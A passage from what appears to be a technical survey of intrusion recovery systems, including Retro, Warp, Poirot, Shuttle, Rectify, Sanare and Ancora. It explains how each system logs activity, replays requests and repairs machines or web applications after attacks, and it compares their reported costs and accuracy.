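| Unhappy student | NoIAN | restored the grades and repeated the accomplice's copy command, which now failed |
| Compromised database | none | restored the database and ran a user's later update again |
| Software installation | NoIAN, NoIANC | removed the browser plug-in and left the browser session to the user |
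| Inexperienced administrator | NoIANC | undid the weak password and, after confirmation, dropped the attacker's session |

Retro's main advantage is that the administrator doesn't have to choose a policy or list files to ignore. In "illegal storage", for example, Retro could trace the attack through the password files without affecting the other users, because it checked whether each login had received different data.

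Kim and colleagues exaggerate the difference when they write that Taser wrongly rolls back hundreds or thousands of files. With the settings its researchers finally chose, Taser wrongly reverted at most 11 changes in any of these scenarios.

The database test was also easier for Retro. In Taser's version, clients connected to a MySQL server over the network. Kim and colleagues used SQLite, which lets a program write directly to a database file, and had a user run an update script on the machine, so Retro could just run the script again. To re-run a database server from its starting point, Retro would have to repeat every client's requests since then, and the clients would not be there to respond. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich listed long-running server processes among the problems they had to solve when they extended Retro to several machines in *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems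 with DARE*.

The result for "software installation" depends partly on the user's judgement. The administrator had installed the wrong plug-in and then used the browser to download some files. Retro could not repeat the browsing by itself because other computers were involved, so it asked the user for help. The user ignored the request, knowing that the browser had not changed anything worth keeping.

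### A malicious login server

The attack that Retro handled worst was a malicious copy of `sshd`. Users could still log in as usual, but every session had passed through the intruder's program. Retro had to repair 530 processes with or without the equivalence checks.

A proper repair would repeat each session with a genuine login server, but Retro cannot rerun the users' own computers. Replaying their recorded network traffic would also fail, because the new session would have different encryption keys. Retro therefore prompted the administrator to redo every session by hand. The test needed only three such requests, but Kim and colleagues concede that the approach would not be practical on a real system. The administrator might instead inspect the files that those sessions had touched. Retro can narrow the search by identifying the sessions, but a person must still make the repairs.

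The researchers hope that someone would detect such a wide attack early. After a few logins, the graph would show that the sessions of unrelated users all depended on one earlier session, and a detector could raise an alarm. Bailey and colleagues report that Zeldovich gave a similar answer when an audience member asked about an attacker who deliberately creates false positives. He said that activity that taints everything could itself be a symptom of an attack. Such a detector would also address King and Chen's worry about an intruder who touches every file, but Retro did not yet use its graph to detect attacks.

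### Output that people and other computers have already received

Retro records everything programs display in a user's terminal. If the output changes during the repair, Retro e-mails the user a comparison of the old and new output. In the "content destruction" case, the user had noticed that some files were missing from a listing, and the comparison showed them back in it.

Notices like this can go to the attackers. In the "unhappy student" attack, an accomplice had copied a file of altered grades. The copy command failed when Retro repeated it, and Retro generated comparisons for the attackers' sessions to tell them about the failure. An administrator who wanted to investigate quietly would have to withhold these messages.

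Network traffic is harder to correct. Retro compares what each program sends during the repair with what it sent originally, and if they differ, it offers the administrator three options. The first is to ignore the difference, which is sensible for the intruder's own connections. The second is to have Retro send the new data and wait for an answer, which suits requests that are safe to repeat, such as looking up a website's address. The third, for the remaining cases, is to deal with the other side by hand, for example if the machine had accepted an incoming e-mail and the repaired mail program responded differently.

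The repair pauses until someone answers. For Eve's bot, the administrator can safely tell Retro to continue without doing anything else. A busy server might have thousands of connections that differ after the repair, and the ten tests do not show how an administrator would cope with that many.

### The cost of recording and repair

Kim and colleagues measured slowdowns of 35% to 127% on a computer using one processor core, and logs of 4 to 150 GB a day. The percentages in the table are the extra time each task took. The figures in the last column are extrapolated from short tests to a full day.

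| Work | Without Retro | Retro on one core | Retro with a spare second core | Logs per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 295 seconds | 557 seconds (89%) | 351 seconds (19%) | 100 to 150 GB |
| Web server sending small files | 7,260 requests a second | 3,195 (127%) | 5,453 (33%) | 100 to 150 GB |
| HotCRP, a website for submitting research papers | 20.4 requests a second | 15.1 (35%) | 20.0 (2%) | 4 GB |

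The first two tests are extreme cases, because they keep the processor fully busy and make many system calls. HotCRP spends more of its time computing, so there is less to record. Its log figure is probably too high for an ordinary day, since the test used the requests from the half hour before a conference deadline.

A spare core removes most of the slowdown by taking over the logging. An owner who needs every core for other work would still see the full slowdown. Taser's recording slowed the system far less in similar tests, although those tests used different hardware and sent the logs to a second machine.

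A 2 TB disk, which cost about $100 at the time, could hold around two weeks of logs at 150 GB a day, just enough to cover Mandiant's overall median of 14 days. At 4 GB a day, it could hold more than a year of logs, well beyond the median for espionage.

Retro keeps its logs from growing even larger by compressing them and by storing hashes, rather than copies, of the data that programs read from files. It also leaves out the data that the compiler and linker read and write, because these programs always produce the same output from the same input. If any of that data becomes suspect during a repair, Retro has to re-run the whole program. Zeldovich told the audience that Retro could record even less, but it would then have to reconstruct more of the graph during a repair.

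Kim reports one small test of repair speed. An attacker adds a line to a log file, and a legitimate program later changes the same file. With almost nothing else in Retro's records, the repair took 0.3 seconds. When the computer had also been compiling the Linux kernel, the records were about 10,000 times larger and the repair took 4.7 seconds. The second repair took roughly 16 times as long, although the thesis and the original paper both give the figure as ten times.

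The increase is small for so much extra history because Retro uses an index to find the entries for a particular process or file, so repair time depends mainly on how much the attack affected. However, the test involved very little damage, and the researchers give no repair times for the ten attacks. For an attack like the malicious login server, they say that the time people spend answering requests would outweigh the computing time.

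### Relying on the kernel

Like Taser, Retro assumes that the intruder doesn't take over the kernel. Eve has administrator rights, but her attack fits this assumption as long as something stops her from using them to alter the kernel. According to Bailey and colleagues, the designers protected Retro with SELinux, a Linux security system that can restrict even the administrator.

The Retro paper calls the assumption potentially dangerous, since people regularly find new flaws in the Linux kernel. It considers recording from outside a virtual machine, as BackTracker does. But Retro needs to identify individual files and processes, and an outside observer cannot do this reliably after an intruder has altered the kernel.

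Retro can also make a successful kernel attack more harmful, because an intruder who reached its logs could read passwords and encryption keys that the machine might otherwise never have saved. Retro's designers suggest encrypting the logs and snapshots, so that the administrator would have to start the machine from a trusted disc and enter a password before a repair.

### Obstacles to everyday use

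Four years after the original paper, Kim wrote that Retro could be "too aggressive" in changing a machine during repair, and that this was blocking its adoption. Retro writes repaired files directly into the live system, so the administrator cannot easily see beforehand what the repair will do. Kim proposed presenting the repair plan as an editable script and keeping the repaired version separate until someone approved it. A working product would also need to undo mistaken repairs and run repairs while people used the machine, whereas Retro's procedure begins with a restart.

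The administrator also has to find the intrusion point, which can be difficult. Kim and colleagues suggested retroactively applying a security patch instead and re-running whatever it affected. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011) developed this idea in Warp.

Kim considers Retro well suited to servers and workstations, but not to web applications. A user's browser runs on another computer, so Retro's logger cannot record what the user saw before clicking a button or editing a page. If an attack had altered the page, Retro could restore the server's files, but it could not determine whether the user would have made the same edit to the original page.

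## Warp: repairing a web application by patching its past

Chandra and colleagues built Warp to repair web applications, which are programs that run on a server, keep their data in a database and send pages to users' browsers. Warp uses Retro's repair loop but also records what happens in the browser, so it can try repeating a user's actions on a clean version of the page.

The researchers explain the design through an attack on a company wiki, a website whose pages users can edit. Employees and customers share the wiki, and each person may edit only certain pages. The attacker uses cross-site scripting, which exploits a site that displays users' text without first making it harmless.

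1. The attacker logs in and saves a script, a short program, in the text of a public page.
2. An employee, once again called Alice, opens the page. Her browser treats the script as part of the wiki and runs it.
3. The script sends requests to the wiki in Alice's name. They give the attacker access to every page that she can open, and copy the script into some of those pages.
4. The attacker uses the new access to alter more pages.
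5. Alice and others keep editing the wiki, including some of the infected pages.

The server receives the script's requests and Alice's own edits from the same browser under the same login, so it cannot tell them apart. Undoing everything that came from her browser would remove her edits along with the attack.

### Running old requests on corrected code

Later, the wiki's developers discover the flaw and publish a patch for the file `calendar.php`. Installing a patch normally prevents new attacks but leaves the existing damage. Warp can also apply the patch to the past by rerunning old requests on the corrected code, which the researchers call retroactive patching.

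Warp records every request and response, the database queries the program made while handling the request, and the program files it loaded. The administrator gives Warp the patch and, if necessary, a date from which it should apply. Warp finds the requests that loaded `calendar.php` and re-runs them. If a request gives the same result as before, it did not exploit the flaw, and Warp moves on. If the result is different, the request may have been an attack, so Warp also re-runs whatever depended on it.

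| Original event | In the repair |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker saves a page containing the script | The corrected code stores the script as harmless text |
| Alice opens the page and her browser runs the script | A copy of her browser opens the clean page, and no script runs |
| The script gives the attacker access to Alice's pages | The request never occurs, so Warp undoes its effects |
| Alice corrects a sentence on the page | Warp makes the same correction on the clean page |
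| The attacker alters one of Alice's pages | The wiki refuses, because the attacker has no access |
| Bob reads a page that the attack never touched | Warp keeps the original result |

Unlike Taser and Retro, Warp doesn't require anyone to find the intrusion point, or even to know that an attack took place. But someone has to discover the flaw while the attack is still within the recovery window.

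When re-run, a program may also give a different result for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as using the time or a random number. Warp records these values and supplies them again when the same line of the program runs again. If it cannot match a value, the repair still removes the attack but may take longer. For instance, if the wiki issues a different cookie (the code that identifies a logged-in browser), Warp has to re-run every page visit that used the old one.

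Some damage comes from a mistake that no patch can fix, such as giving the wrong person access to a page. The administrator can have Warp cancel the page visit in which the mistake happened. Ordinary users can also cancel their own past visits, but Warp normally abandons the cancellation if it would create a conflict for another user.

### Keeping every version of every row

Re-running an old request requires the data as it was when the request first ran. Warp's time-travel database therefore keeps all versions of each row, with the period during which each version was current. If Warp restored the whole database instead, it would have to repeat every later change by every user.

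| Page | Text | Valid from | Valid until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Welcome | Monday 09:00 | Tuesday 14:00 |
| 5 | Welcome, plus the script | Tuesday 14:00 | now |
| 6 | Closed on Friday | Wednesday 10:00 | now |

To roll page 5 back to just before the attack, Warp deletes the second version and makes the first one current again. Page 6 stays as it is, so Warp does not need to repeat Wednesday's edit. When Warp re-runs a query that only reads, it can look up the versions that were current when the query first ran, without rolling anything back.

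Warp must also find out which later queries the repair affects. It first selects the later queries that use any table the repair changes, then repeats those queries and compares the new answers with the old ones. The first step is fast, but on its own it would link users who had nothing to do with each other. Repeating queries is more accurate, but doing it for every query would be slow.

Warp finds the queries that a repair might affect by dividing each table into partitions, based on the columns that the program uses to look up rows. A wiki might look up pages by title or by the last person to edit them. If the repair changes a page titled "Welcome" that Bob edited last, Warp repeats the queries that searched for that title or for pages Bob edited last. It skips a query for pages that Carol edited last. When Warp cannot tell which partitions a query used, it assumes that the query read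 them all. It re-runs the whole request only if a repeated query gives a different answer.

Queries that change data need more care, because they may apply to different rows after the repair. Suppose a legitimate request archived every page whose last editor was Bob, and the attack had altered that set of pages. Warp first finds the rows that match the query's condition in the repaired history. It then rolls back those rows and the rows the query originally changed, and runs the query again.

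The wiki can stay open during all this. Warp numbers each repaired state of the database as a generation. Users keep working in the current generation while Warp builds the next one, and each version of a row carries the first and last generation to which it belongs. A query at time *T* in generation *G* sees only the versions for which

start time ≤ *T* ≤ end time and start generation ≤ *G* ≤ end generation

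If someone edits a page that is under repair, Warp repeats the edit in the next generation. It copies edits made to other pages into that generation unchanged. Near the end of the repair, it briefly pauses the site, applies the last few requests and switches everyone to the repaired generation.

Warp adds these columns by rewriting the program's queries, so the program does not have to change. The prototype handles neither transactions with several statements nor foreign keys, the rules that tie a row in one table to a row in another. MediaWiki, the wiki software the researchers tested, worked without them, but software that handles orders or payments often needs both.

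### Repeating Alice's typing and clicks

After removing the script from the page, Warp still has to determine which of the later requests came from Alice. It uses an extension in her browser that records her typing and clicks and sends the record to the server. During the repair, Warp starts a copy of the browser on the server, opens the clean page and repeats her actions. The requests this produces are Alice's, and Warp undoes any original request that no longer occurs, because it came from the script.

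A browser represents a page as a tree of elements, such as links, buttons and text boxes, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The extension records which element Alice used rather than its position on the screen, because the attack may have moved things around. If the script had added an invisible block at the top of the page, a click in the original position might land on the wrong link during the repair. Warp instead looks for the same element and repeats the action only if the element has not changed.

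Text boxes are an exception, since editing a wiki page means editing a box that already contains the page's text. Suppose the script had added an advertisement to a page of office hours:

- Alice opened the text "Open 9 to 5. Buy cheap watches!"
- She changed it to "Open 9 to 6. Buy cheap watches!"
- The clean page contains "Open 9 to 5."

Warp compares the three texts, finds that Alice changed only the 5 to a 6, and saves "Open 9 to 6." This is a three-way merge, the method programmers use to combine two people's changes to one file.

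An attacker could target the browser records. Each browser's log is identified by a long random number that is hard to guess, so an attacker cannot easily upload false entries in Alice's name. Each browser also has its own storage limit, so one user cannot fill the space and push out everyone else's records.

Warp's replay can go wrong when a user's click depends on text elsewhere on the page. *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* (Chandra, 2013), a thesis on Warp and two related systems, gives the example of a payment site. An attacker sets up a transfer of $1,000 but makes the page show $500, and the user clicks the button to approve it. The repaired page shows $1,000, but the button is the same, so Warp replays the click and completes the transfer.

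Brown and Patterson's e-mail server is more cautious, because it cancels a deletion if the user had seen a different version of the message before deleting it. Warp leaves such rules to the application's developers, who can write a replay program that reports a conflict if the amount has changed. They would need to think of every case in which one part of a page influences what a user does in another.

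### Leaving conflicts for the next login

Suppose the attacker created a new wiki page and Alice added a paragraph to it. The repair removes the page, so Warp has nowhere to put her paragraph. It records a conflict, stops replaying her browser and continues the repair for everyone else. For the moment, it treats her later requests as unchanged.

When Alice next logs in, the wiki takes her to a page that explains the conflict. It shows the page as she originally saw it, the repaired version and the action that Warp could not repeat. In the prototype, she can only cancel the original visit, and must then redo by hand anything she wants to keep. Until she decides, the wiki lacks the change that caused the conflict.

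This improves on Retro, which pauses the whole repair until someone responds to its prompts about network traffic. Alice is also more likely than an administrator to know what she meant. But if a user never logs in again, the conflict remains unresolved unless an administrator settles it.

The researchers measured how many conflicts the browser replay avoids. In each test, eight users visited an infected page and then edited the wiki. The table shows how many of the eight had a conflict after the repair.

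| What the script did | No browser replay | Replay without text merging | Full replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read pages without changing them | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Added text to the victim's page | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Overwrote the victim's page | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Without the replay, Warp could not confirm that even the harmless script had changed nothing, so it had to ask every victim. Merging helped when the script had added text, but no method could apply a user's edits if the page's text had been completely different when the user made them.

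### Six attacks on MediaWiki

Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia. They did not change MediaWiki's code, but they wrote 89 lines of annotations specifying how Warp should identify and partition the rows of MediaWiki's 42 tables. They then staged attacks on five real flaws in MediaWiki and recreated one mistake by an administrator. Each attack test had 100 users: an attacker, three victims and 96 others who read and edited pages.

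Two of the attacks were forms of cross-site scripting. In a third, SQL injection, the attacker slips a database command into a request, in this case to add text to every page. The other two were harder to untangle:

- **Forged login.** The attacker's website secretly logs the victims out of the wiki and back in under the attacker's account, so they make their edits under the wrong name. A full repair has to move the edits to the victims' own accounts.
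- **Clickjacking.** The attacker's website loads the wiki in an invisible frame. The victims think they are clicking on the attacker's site, but they are changing the wiki.

In the sixth test, an administrator gave a user access by mistake, and the user edited pages that should have been off limits.

Warp repaired all six. The original time in the table is the processing time that the server needed for the whole test.

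| Scenario | Page visits re-run | Database queries re-run | Original time | Repair time | Users with conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting through a link | 14 of 1,011 | 1.0% | 180 s | 18 s | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting stored in a page | 14 of 1,007 | 1.2% | 179 s | 17 s | 0 |
| SQL injection | 22 of 1,005 | 2.1% | 178 s | 30 s | 0 |
| Administrator's mistake | 13 of 1,000 | 0.8% | 177 s | 11 s | 1 |
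| Forged login | all 1,005 | 81% | 175 s | 1,645 s | 0 |
| Clickjacking | all 1,011 | 94% | 174 s | 1,752 s | 3 |

The conflicts were reasonable. The three clickjacking victims had never meant to edit the wiki, so they would presumably cancel those visits. The other conflict involved the user who had received access by mistake and could no longer edit the page.

In the first four scenarios, Warp re-ran little and finished in a fraction of the original time. But those tests put the affected visits at the end, when little other work could depend on them. The researchers repeated the first scenario with the victims at the start. Warp still re-ran only 14 page visits, but the number of queries it re-ran rose from 258 to 1,800, and the repair took 67 seconds. Most real attacks would resemble this second version, because people usually discover them late.

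The size of the site had less effect on repair time. With 5,000 users and about 50 times as much activity, three of the four repairs took between 42 and 57 seconds. Repairing the SQL injection took 273 seconds because the attack had altered every user's pages.

The patches in the last two rows affect everybody. The clickjacking patch adds a line to every response the wiki sends, and the forged-login patch adds a hidden code to the login form. Warp therefore re-ran everything, which took about ten times as long as the original work. For a server that is busy a tenth of the time, repairing two weeks of history at that rate would take another two weeks. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the slowness to their unoptimised program, which they expected to be much faster in another programming language.

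Recording reduced the server's throughput by 24% to 27%. On one processor core, MediaWiki served 6.43 page views a second instead of 8.46, and handled 5.26 edits a second instead of 7.19. Throughput fell by roughly another quarter during a repair. The extension added about a hundredth of a second to page load time.

The logs took up 2 to 3.2 GB a day on a fully loaded server. At the higher rate, a 1 TB disk could hold about ten months of history, more than twice the median of 122 days that Mandiant reported for discovering espionage.

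### Comparison with tracing taint through the program

*Data Recovery for Web Applications* (Akkuş and Goel, 2010), published a year before Warp, describes a system that recovers from data-corrupting bugs by tracking taint through a web application and its database. The administrator identifies the faulty request, and the system replays later requests in a separate copy of the application to trace where the corrupted values went. It then generates compensating transactions that restore the old values. As in Taser, the administrator can compare several policies and list data that should not spread taint.

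One test used a bug in Drupal, a program for managing websites. An administrator corrected a typo in a poll, and the bug erased the record of who had voted, so people could vote again. A correct repair had to undo seven of the 118 requests in the test. The most precise policy that missed nothing also marked 89 unrelated requests, which were connected through a table of login sessions that every request reads and updates. The false positives disappeared after the researchers told the system to ignore that table and two others.

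Policies that tracked dependencies only through the database, and not through the program's own calculations, missed 16 to 18 of the 38 queries that the repair should have undone, and left duplicate votes behind.

Chandra and colleagues ran Warp on four of the five bugs. The fifth was in WordPress, which did not support Warp's database. The false positives for Akkuş and Goel's system are for the best of its policies that had no false negatives.

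| Bug | Requests to undo | Akkuş and Goel: false positives | After ignoring some tables | Warp: false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drupal: lost voting record | 7 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Drupal: lost comments | 1 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Gallery2: lost permissions | 1 | 82 | 10 | 0 |
| Gallery2: resized images | 1 | 119 | 0 | 0 |

Warp needed only the patch for each bug, which is an advantage over the other system, where someone had to find the faulty request and choose which tables to ignore. But these bugs hardly tested Warp's ability to trace how damage spreads, because in three of the four cases, undoing the single faulty request would have repaired all the damage.

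Chandra and colleagues also say that Warp never has false negatives. That claim is true for data that passes through the program and the database, but not for decisions that people make after reading a page with false information. In the payment example, Warp's standard replay would leave the fraudulent transfer in place.

### Poirot: checking old requests against a patch

Warp treats a request as suspect if it loaded a patched file, even if it never used the part that changed. This wastes a lot of work, because large programs keep widely used code in a few files. Of 34 security patches for MediaWiki that Chandra examined, 17 changed files that every request loads.

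Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich (2012), in *Efficient Patch-based Auditing for Web Application Vulnerabilities*, present Poirot, which picks out the suspects more precisely. In principle, it runs each old request twice, with and without the patch, and reports those for which the results differ. Doing this in full would take at least twice as long as the original work, so Poirot takes several shortcuts:

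1. It records which parts of the program each request used, and skips requests that never reached the patched part.
2. It runs the remaining requests once, and splits the run in two only when it reaches a patched function. If both versions of the function give the same result, it continues with one of them.
3. It stops after the last patched function, since the rest of the run cannot differ.
4. It groups requests that followed the same path through the program, works out the steps they share once, and repeats only the steps that depend on each request's own data.

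For example, a page might greet visitors by name, and the patch might stop an attacker from entering a script as the name. Requests from Alice, Bob and the attacker all follow the same path through the code. In Chandra's version of this example, Poirot can reuse most of the work, repeating only six of the program's 20 instructions for each visitor. Alice's and Bob's greetings are the same with and without the patch, but the attacker's is different, so Poirot reports that request.

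The researchers tested Poirot on 100,000 requests modelled on real Wikipedia traffic, which had originally taken 3.4 hours to run. For 29 of the 34 patches, the check took less than a fifth of a second, because no request had used the patched code. The other five patches affected code that every request used, and checking them took between 4 and 17 minutes, 12 to 51 times faster than the original run. Chandra estimates that Warp alone would have needed 1.4 days for each of the 17 patches to widely used files.

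Poirot found all the attacks the researchers had planted. The only false positives came from the clickjacking patch, which changes every response and so caused Poirot to report every request. Recording made the average request about 14% slower and cut throughput by 10% to 20%, though Warp and Poirot can share much of their logs.

Poirot finds only the requests through which an attack may have entered, and Warp has to trace and repair the consequences. Poirot's list can still be useful without a repair. In March 2012, a flaw became public in GitHub, a site for sharing program code, that let any user replace another user's login key. GitHub disabled everyone's keys and asked all users to confirm them. With Poirot, it could have asked only the users whose keys had changed in a request on the list.

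### Where retroactive patching falls short

Warp cannot take back leaked data, but it can help identify what leaked by listing queries that returned private data originally and did not in the repaired history. Poirot can do something similar, and in tests on HotCRP, the program for managing research papers, it detected attacks on four flaws that leaked confidential information, such as reviewers' private comments, and produced no false positives. Course notes from the University of Washington list a later system, Rail (2014), that used selective replay to detect leaks.

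Stolen passwords are harder to deal with. If a script steals Alice's password and the attacker later logs in with it, the attacker's requests do not exploit the flaw, so the patch does not change them. Warp can undo the attacker's actions if Alice identifies her own browsers, or if the administrator knows the attacker's network address. The administrator could also have Warp change the password retroactively, but Alice's own logins with the old password might then fail too, and she could lose legitimate work.

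As with Retro, if a program behaves unpredictably, the repaired state may differ in ways unrelated to the attack. In the MediaWiki tests, this mainly caused extra work. MediaWiki caches the results of some requests, and repairs sometimes discarded those results, so Warp re-ran 32 page visits for one of the scripting attacks with 5,000 users, compared with 14 in the smaller test.

Recording everything people type creates the same privacy risk as Retro's logs, which can also contain passwords. Besides encryption, Chandra suggests having the replay treat a password as correct without storing it. Keeping each log on the user's own computer would avoid giving attackers one central target, but the repair would have to wait for every computer to come online.

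The prototypes assume that the application's code never changes except through the patch under repair. A real site may install several updates a year. Warp would have to restore the version in use at the time of each request, and developers would have to adapt the patch to each version. Chandra points out that large projects like MediaWiki already adapt patches to older versions, but smaller ones may not. A patch that also adds features changes the results of legitimate requests, which causes needless re-running and conflicts.

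Warp also depends on the attacker staying inside the web application. If the attacker uses a flaw to open a command shell on the server, as Eve did in the attack on Retro's machine, Warp has no record of what happens there, and its logs are no longer reliable.

Warp's need for a browser extension may limit it most in practice. A company could install the extension on its employees' computers, but customers who visit the wiki occasionally are unlikely to install it. If a customer without the extension opens an infected page, Warp can only warn that the browser may have received a malicious page, and the customer has to look through later changes and cancel the unwanted ones. Chandra thought that code in the web pages could do the recording instead. Later systems such as *Ancora* (2025) use the system calls that a malicious request triggers on the server.

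## Recovering cloud applications without changing their code

Warp did not change MediaWiki's code, but it needed annotations for the wiki's tables, control of the database and an extension in every user's browser. Many companies rent a cloud platform, where the provider runs the servers and databases and the customer only uploads an application. The customer may not control the database software, or even have the application's source code. Researchers at INESC-ID, an institute in Lisbon, designed the recovery systems Shuttle, Rectify and Sanare for this situation. The systems differ mainly in how they identify the changes each web request caused.

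### Shuttle: replaying requests on rented machines

*Shuttle*, by Nascimento and Correia (2015), describes a recovery service that the cloud provider would build into its platform. A proxy in front of the application logs each request and gives it a number. A modified database library attaches that number to every read and write. The database servers record which requests used each item and in what order, so Shuttle doesn't have to infer what a request read or changed.

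It also takes snapshots while the application is running. The administrator sets a time. Requests that arrived before then use the old version of each item, while later ones write to a new version. This prevents a request from being only partly included in the snapshot, in which case a replay might repeat changes that the snapshot already contained.

The repair has four steps:

1. The administrator chooses a snapshot from before the attack and either removes the malicious requests from the log or installs corrected software on which they will fail.
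2. Shuttle creates a second branch of the data from that snapshot. Users carry on in the old branch, much as they do in Warp's current generation.
3. Shuttle rents extra machines, which send the legitimate requests to the application again.
4. It briefly holds new requests, replays whatever users did during the repair, and moves everyone to the new branch.

A replay like this could have taken days on Brown and Patterson's e-mail server. Shuttle is faster because it sorts the requests into clusters that share no data and replays the clusters in parallel. On a question-and-answer site, for example, it must replay the answers and votes under one question in order, but it can replay those under another question at the same time.

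Nascimento and Correia tested this on Amazon's cloud with a site of that kind, using data from Stack Exchange. Replaying a million requests took 9 minutes with clusters and 29 minutes without, and the rented machines cost less than a dollar. With users sending 400 requests a second during the repair, the hold at the end lasted 46 seconds with clusters and 18 minutes without.

The site suited the method well because only 5% of the requests changed anything and the questions were independent of one another. In a smaller sample of 100,000 requests, Shuttle found 6,992 clusters. If questions with the same tag had depended on each other, there would have been only 56. As with Retro, false dependencies slow recovery but don't cause legitimate work to be lost.

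Shuttle can also replay requests selectively. In one scenario, an attacker with a stolen password changed 48 of a user's answers, and nobody noticed for ten days. Selective replay repeated 52 requests, or 253 if no snapshot contained the original text, while a full replay would have repeated at least 38,620. But the administrator must first identify the malicious requests, and Shuttle cannot use clusters in this mode.

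Like the e-mail server's replay, a full replay removes changes that an intruder made from a command shell. However, it can restore the attacker's data when a legitimate request contains it. In Warp's office-hours example, Alice's edit also contained the script's advertisement. Warp could separate her changes from the advertisement, but Shuttle would resend her original request and restore the advertisement.

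### Rectify: following one malicious blog post

*Rectify* (Matos, Pardal and Correia, 2017) treats the application as a black box. One proxy logs the web requests and another logs the statements that change the database, but neither log shows which request caused which statement. Rectify learns these links from examples. Before it can protect an application, it sends the application one request of each kind, one at a time, and records the statements that follow.

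Suppose the small firm has a blog. During this training, Rectify sent a test post and detected that the database updated the author's "last active" time and added a row to the `posts` table with the title and text from the request. Later, an intruder publishes a post offering a box of paper for 1.

1. The proxies log the request and its two statements, along with the rows they changed, user 7 and post 812.
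2. The administrator finds the post and selects the request in the log. Rectify compares its address and parameter names with the examples and classifies it as a new post.
3. Rectify takes the two statements from the example, fills in the intruder's title and text, and leaves other values blank.
4. It searches the database log for the most similar statements, and finds those for user 7 and post 812.
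5. It deletes post 812. For user 7, it recalculates the row from the legitimate changes in the log and writes back the result.

Carol had commented on the post to ask whether the price was right. Her comment's row refers to post 812, and a database normally does not let a row refer to a deleted row. Rectify therefore deletes her comment too. Warp would at least have reported a conflict to her. If Bob had copied the false price into a post of his own, Rectify would leave it there, because it does not trace data that later requests read and copied.

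Training cannot cover SQL injection, because the attacker could insert any command. Instead, Rectify matches all the legitimate requests from around the same time to their database statements, and attributes the remaining statements to the attack. This worked in all six examples that the researchers tried. However, if a legitimate request was of a kind not included in training, its statements would also remain unmatched, and Rectify would attribute them to the attack.

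The researchers tried 42 standard classification algorithms on WordPress, LimeSurvey (a program for running surveys) and MediaWiki. Several made no mistakes in recognising requests or finding their statements. Others recognised requests well but failed completely to find the statements. The test was fairly easy, since it used only ten web addresses per application, all with a regular structure. On a sample application that used the same address for every page and named the page in a parameter, every algorithm recognised less than 20% of requests correctly.

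### Sanare: adding files and other web services

Many applications also store files and call outside services, for instance to take payments. In *Sanare*, first posted as a preprint in 2021, Matos, Pardal and Correia extend the method to both and drop the requirement for regular addresses.

Sanare's matching program, Matchare, compares one request with one operation at a time. The operation can be a database statement, a file change or a call to another service. A small neural network estimates the probability that the request caused the operation, and Sanare accepts the match if that probability is at least 70%. Similar text is an important clue, because text typed into a form, such as a title, often reappears in the database. During a repair, Matchare checks the malicious request against every operation logged within a short time of it.

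Sanare then looks for indirect damage. It follows links between database rows and treats every later request in the same login session as dependent on the malicious one. If a malicious script had sent a request from Alice's browser, Sanare would therefore also undo her own later work in that session.

To repair a row or file, Sanare restores the last version from before the attack, so it loses any legitimate changes made since. Rectify instead recalculates a damaged row with the legitimate changes included. For outside services, the administrator has to set up a compensating action in advance, such as a refund, and the service has to accept it. If any part of the database and file repair fails, Sanare cancels the rest so that the application isn't left half repaired.

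| | Shuttle | Rectify | Sanare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications tested | question-and-answer site | WordPress, LimeSurvey, MediaWiki | WordPress, GitLab, ownCloud |
| Loss of throughput | 11.5% to 14% | 14% to 18% | 12% to 17% |
| Logs per million requests | 10.7 GB | 5.1 to 8.2 GB | 17.4 to 28.6 GB |
| Repair time | 9 minutes to replay a million requests | 12 seconds for one malicious request, 16 minutes for 1,000 | 2 to 6 seconds for one, 2 to 5 minutes for 60 |

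Nascimento and Correia report Shuttle's throughput loss as 13% and 16%, but they calculate those percentages relative to the lower throughput with Shuttle running. Most of Shuttle's log is copies of the pages sent to users, which Shuttle needs only to check whether a replayed request gives a different response.

Storage is a minor obstacle for all three. At a million requests a month, Sanare could cover the 122-day median that Mandiant reports for espionage with about 70 to 115 GB.

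### When the matching is wrong

Rectify and Sanare can leave damage behind if they miss a database statement issued by a malicious request, or remove legitimate data if they match the wrong statement to it. Shuttle avoids both errors for the requests it logs, because it directly records the links between requests and database operations.

Matos and colleagues report that, in tests, 97% to 98% of the matches Matchare accepted were correct, and that it found 98% of the true matches. They conclude that Sanare would handle about 97 of every 100 requests without a mistake.

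That conclusion doesn't follow, because about half the pairs in the test were true matches. In a real log, nearly all the operations around a malicious request come from other people. Matchare wrongly accepted 2.2% of the false database pairs. If an attack caused two statements and users caused 500 others at about the same time, that rate would produce 11 wrong matches. Sanare would then reverse 13 statements, only two of which were the attacker's.

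*Ancora* reports a retest with much the same result. The researchers counted a repair as accurate only if Sanare identified exactly the right operations for a request.

| Simultaneous users | Accurate for the database | Accurate for files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 44% | 44% |
| 50 | 29% | 27% |
| 150 | 24% | 26% |

In one test, 30 simulated users generated about 5,400 database writes in a minute, while an attacker made two malicious writes and installed a small program for running commands on the server. Sanare selected both malicious writes and 13 legitimate ones. It missed the attacker's program because no request in its training had created a file in that way. The researchers were comparing Sanare with their own system, so they had an interest in the result, but the arithmetic above makes it plausible.

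Sanare can show the administrator its proposed matches before it changes anything. A lower threshold would make it miss fewer malicious statements, but on a busy site the administrator would have to pick the few malicious ones out of a long list of innocent ones.

To identify a request's effects without learned matching, Ancora marks in the system call log when the server starts and stops working on each request. While a request is running, it normally has a database connection to itself, so any statement on that connection belongs to it. Ancora also follows any programs that the request starts, which is how it found the file that Sanare missed. With up to 150 simultaneous users, 99.9% of Ancora's repairs were accurate.

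This precision requires far more storage, averaging 580 KB per request, or 580 GB per million. Ancora also cut throughput by up to 17.8%. It fails if a separate program pools connections between the application and the database. Ancora repeats the recorded legitimate statements on a clean copy of the database without rerunning the application, so an order that had already used a false price would keep it.

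### How much has to change

Rectify and Sanare do leave the application's source code alone, but all three designs make other demands.

| | Platform | Application | Training | Administrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
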